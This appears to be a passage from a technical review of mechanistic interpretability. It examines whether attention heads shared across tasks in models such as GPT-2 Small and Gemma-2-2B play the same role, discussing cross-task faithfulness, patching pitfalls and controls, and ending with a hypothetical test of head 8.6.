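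Each set of heads is scored by the share of the lost preference for the right answer that it restored, compared with the average set on the same relation. Sets found on the relation being tested scored 0.512 above average, those from a related relation 0.069 above, and those from an unrelated one 0.054 below. The sets therefore seem to mix general heads with more specialized ones.

However, removing the heads found on a mixture of all the relations restored 146% of the lost preference on average. The removal evidently did more than undo the distraction, so the benefit doesn't show what the heads do.

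### Running one task's circuit on another task

Cross-task faithfulness measures how well the circuit for one task performs another. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, computed it for nine tasks in GPT-2 Small. They kept the circuit's connections and replaced the values of all others with those from an altered prompt that calls for a different answer. They used the same kind of scale as Nikankin and colleagues, where 0 is the score with everything ablated and 1 is the full model's score.

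One way to compare tasks is to divide the score of task $A$'s circuit on task $B$ by the score of $B$'s own circuit on $B$. A value near 1 means $A$'s circuit does about as well on $B$ as $B$'s own circuit.

Scoring each circuit on the other circuit's task can distinguish pairs of circuits that have similar overlap. In one pair of tasks, the model names either the country for a given capital or a category, such as "gems" after "diamonds, and other". The two circuits had a node IoU of 0.58. The category circuit scored 0.61 on the capital task, but the capital circuit scored only 0.2 on the category task. The circuits for two tasks about larger numbers, one with prices and the other with sequences, had a similar IoU of 0.64, and each did well on the other task.

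The result is lopsided because the category circuit was much larger than the others. It also did moderately well on two unrelated tasks. A circuit that contained the whole model would score 1 on every task, so a high score from a large circuit is weak evidence that two tasks have anything particular in common.

A circuit can also have a high cross-task faithfulness score because it leaves out components that make the answer worse. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) points out that including helpful components raises this score. In GPT-2 Small, for example, omitting the negative name mover heads would raise the score on IOI, even though those heads are part of how the model does the task.

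The score also depends on what researchers keep. Makou and colleagues found that keeping every outgoing connection of a circuit's components, instead of only those the search had selected, raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

Even with a small circuit and strict scoring, cross-task faithfulness shows only that the same components are enough for two tasks, not that each component does the same job in both. The swaps in the image and box studies have the same limit.

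### Tests of the parts of a role

Inspecting attention, comparing write directions and comparing paths each examine one or two parts of a component's role, so each can miss differences in the other parts. The inhibition heads in GPT-2 Medium attend to plausible words on the color questions but don't help with the answer. The heads that Pandey studied in Gemma-2-2B write in similar directions for sycophancy and true-or-false questions, but removing them changed accuracy on the true-or-false questions by only one point. In the same model, the effects of individual connections were almost perfectly correlated between the two tasks, but connections can have similar effects while carrying different information.

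All three methods also compare measurements from separate runs. Cross-task patching directly tests whether a component's output from one task works in the other. The result is most informative when researchers also predict how the patch will affect particular later components. In the repair of the color task, for example, the change in the mover heads' attention was better evidence of inhibition than the gain in accuracy.

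### Activations the model would not produce

Patching can combine two ordinary activations into one that the model never produces. Grant and colleagues prove this with a geometric example. Suppose activations have two coordinates and always lie within 1 of the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the origin.

A patched activation can mislead researchers about an intermediate step even if it doesn't affect the final answer. Cross-task patching seems especially prone to this problem because the rest of the model is still processing a different kind of text.

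To illustrate how a patch can work through a dormant pathway, Makelov and colleagues use a tiny network that copies its input, $x$:

$$(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x), \qquad \text{output} = 2h_2 + h_3$$

Only $h_3$ carries the input to the output, because the output ignores $h_1$ and $h_2$ is always zero. Suppose a researcher patches from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$. The two inputs differ along this direction because of $h_1$, and the patch adds half of that difference to each coordinate. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The patch has the same effect as replacing $h_3$ with 5, although it does not change $h_3$.

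They found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. They trained a direction in the layer 8 MLP block to switch the position signal in IOI, although this block contributes little to the task. Patching along the direction reduced the logit difference by 46.7%. After they removed the part of the direction that the block's output weights ignore, patching reduced it by only 13.5%. Patching the whole block slightly increased the logit difference.

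A direction in the residual stream after layer 8 passed the equivalent check. Patching along it reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, so the model preferred the wrong name on average. The reduction was still 127.5% after the researchers removed the part of the direction that the name mover heads' queries can't read.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) regard such cases as ordinary facts about the geometry of a network's representations and reject the word "illusion" for them. They show that the check can also reject a good direction. In the tiny network, removing the part of the $h_3$ direction that the output ignores leaves only 20% of the patch's effect.

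This counterexample depends on scaling. Removing part of a direction shortens it, which weakens the patch. If the remaining part is rescaled to length 1, as in Makelov and colleagues' code, patching along it has the full effect. The same is true of the misleading direction, because the tiny network's output depends on only one direction. The rescaled check therefore can't distinguish the two directions in this network, though it can still be useful in a larger one.

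Wu and colleagues also object that the patch in layer 8 changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. They note that a drop in the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would halve the logit difference without changing the answer. But in GPT-2 Small the logit difference starts at about 3.5, so losing almost half of it is a substantial change. Still, a patch that works mainly through a normally inactive pathway is weak evidence of what a component does in ordinary runs.

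Liu and Chen tested whether bad patches can be identified by how unusual the inserted activation is, using hidden pathways they had added to four models. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two common distance measures did worse than chance at finding the patches that succeeded through these pathways, with AUROCs between 0.21 and 0.46.

Training a direction to change the answer makes the problem worse, because the trained direction can end up using the hidden pathway. For three of the four kinds of pathway, 81% to 100% of the successful patches along trained directions on this task depended mainly on the added pathways. In GPT-2, penalizing unusual activity in later layers during training reduced this share from nearly all to under 5%. Inserting a head's whole output avoids this risk because it doesn't require searching for a direction that works.

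### A shared answer format

Two tasks can also seem to share reasoning when they share only a way of answering. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, the researchers acknowledge that their yes-or-no tasks leave this possibility open. They selected eight heads in Pythia-410M using prompts that contain different numbers of two symbols and ask for "yes" or "no". They then ablated these heads while the model read 16 short reports and judged whether more of them supported one state than the other, such as a door being open rather than closed.

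Intervening on the symbolic heads lowered accuracy on the second task by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers and 15.2 for heads selected on the reports themselves. These heads therefore matter for that task. But the researchers intervened only at the last token, where the model produces its answer, so the heads might just help it write "yes" or "no".

Changing the answer words helps test this. In another experiment on the symbolic prompts, the researchers selected heads using "various" and "successful" as the answers, then kept the same heads while changing the words. Ablating these heads removed 77% of the effect of the symbol counts when the answers were "yes" and "no", but only 38% when they were "cat" and "dog". Ablating random heads removed about 5% to 8%. The selected heads aren't tied to one pair of words, but their importance depends strongly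 on how the model has to answer. Changing the answer words in the task about reports would test shared reasoning more directly.

### Controls for patching

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) uses several controls that address these problems. The model completes patterns of arbitrary words. In an ABA pattern the third word repeats the first, as in "lamp river lamp", and in an ABB pattern it repeats the second. Earlier research had found three groups of heads for this task. Abstraction heads represent the words as variables, induction heads predict which variable comes next, and retrieval heads recover the actual word.

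Wessel stored the outputs of induction and retrieval heads from prompts with ten examples, then inserted them into Gemma-2-2B's run on a prompt with no examples. This raised accuracy on ABA patterns from 1% to 56%. Doing the same with random heads gave less than 1%, so the improvement was specific to the selected heads.

The next control changed the rule in the source prompt. When the model had the same two words to complete, outputs from an ABA prompt made it favor the first word, and outputs from an ABB prompt made it favor the second. A general boost to copying would have had the same effect in both cases. Yang and colleagues similarly used a related task as the source, with currencies and capitals, but this control also predicts which new answer the model should favor.

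These source prompts contained the word to be copied, so the inserted outputs could have carried the word instead of the rule. To test this, Wessel used source prompts that followed the same rule as the target prompt but shared no words with it, and patched only the induction heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, with one example in the target prompt, accuracy on ABA patterns rose from 60% to 83% whether or not the words matched. In Gemma-2-2B, outputs from prompts with different words had only 69% of the effect of outputs from prompts with matching words. The induction heads in Llama seem to carry the rule almost independently of the words, while those in Gemma also carry something specific to the words.

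In another experiment, Wessel multiplied a function vector by 25 and added it to the residual stream. This raised Gemma's accuracy on ABA patterns without examples from 1% to 86%. A random vector of the same length gave 0.5%, so adding a large vector was not enough by itself. Even with this control, the experiment shows only how Gemma responds to an amplified vector.

Ablating the retrieval heads reduced accuracy with the function vector from 86% to 13%, as expected if the heads have to read the vector's signal. But those heads recover the answer, so ablating them would probably reduce accuracy on this task however the signal arrived. A more specific test would measure whether the function vector changes where the heads attend.

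### Applying the tests to one shared head

These results suggest an order for testing whether a shared component has the same role:

1. Describe the component's role on the first task, including what it responds to, what it writes and which later components use the output.
2. Derive a prediction for the second task before looking at the component's behavior there, along with the predictions of rival roles.
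3. Intervene on the second task, with controls that match the intervention in size and location.
4. Check the effect on the named later components as well as on the answer.
5. Look for prompts on which the proposed role should fail or make the answer worse.

Head 8.6 in GPT-2 Small is a good candidate for this kind of test. It is one of four inhibition heads in the IOI circuit, all of which are also active in the Laundry List task, where the model has to name the list item that isn't repeated. The following experiment is hypothetical.

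In the proposed account of IOI, head 8.6 attends to the repeated name and writes the position of that name's first mention, which makes the name mover heads attend less to that position. Alternatively, head 8.6 may write the name itself, which would make the name mover heads attend less to that word wherever it appears.

For the second task, suppose a prompt lists a cup and a pen, then mentions the cup again. The right answer is "pen", so 8.6 should normally signal the first position. The researchers would replace 8.6's output on this prompt with its output on one of two IOI sentences. Both sentences repeat "John", but "John" is the first name in one and the second in the other.

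| Position of "John" in the inserted sentence | If 8.6 writes a position | If 8.6 writes the word to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| First | Mover heads still avoid "cup" | Mover heads attend more to "cup" |
| Second | Mover heads avoid "pen" and attend more to "cup" | Mover heads attend more to "cup", by about the same amount |

The comparison between the rows matters because both sentences should have similar effects if the patch merely disrupts the model. Repeating the experiment with other names would check that the signal doesn't depend on "John". The researchers should also patch other heads in layer 8 and insert random vectors of the same length as head 8.6's output. To predict the size of the change, they could first swap 8.6's output between the two IOI sentences and measure how far the mover heads' attention shifts.

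They would then use path patching to insert the output only into the queries of the mover heads, such as 9.9. If 8.6 has the proposed role, the mover heads' attention should change, but the model might still answer "pen" because the other three inhibition heads would still signal the cup's position.

A positive result would show only that head 8.6 can be made to play this role, not that it does so on unaltered list prompts. To test that, the researchers could replace the head's output on those prompts with its average output over prompts that repeat each item equally often. If the head does play the role, the mover heads should then attend more to "cup".

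The hardest test would be a prompt whose correct answer is the item mentioned twice, "cup". If head 8.6 suppresses repeated words in general, it should still steer the mover heads away from "cup" and make the correct answer less likely. If it steered them toward "cup" instead, the proposed role would be wrong. The head might only mark where a repeated word first appeared, while other components determine whether that word becomes more or less likely.
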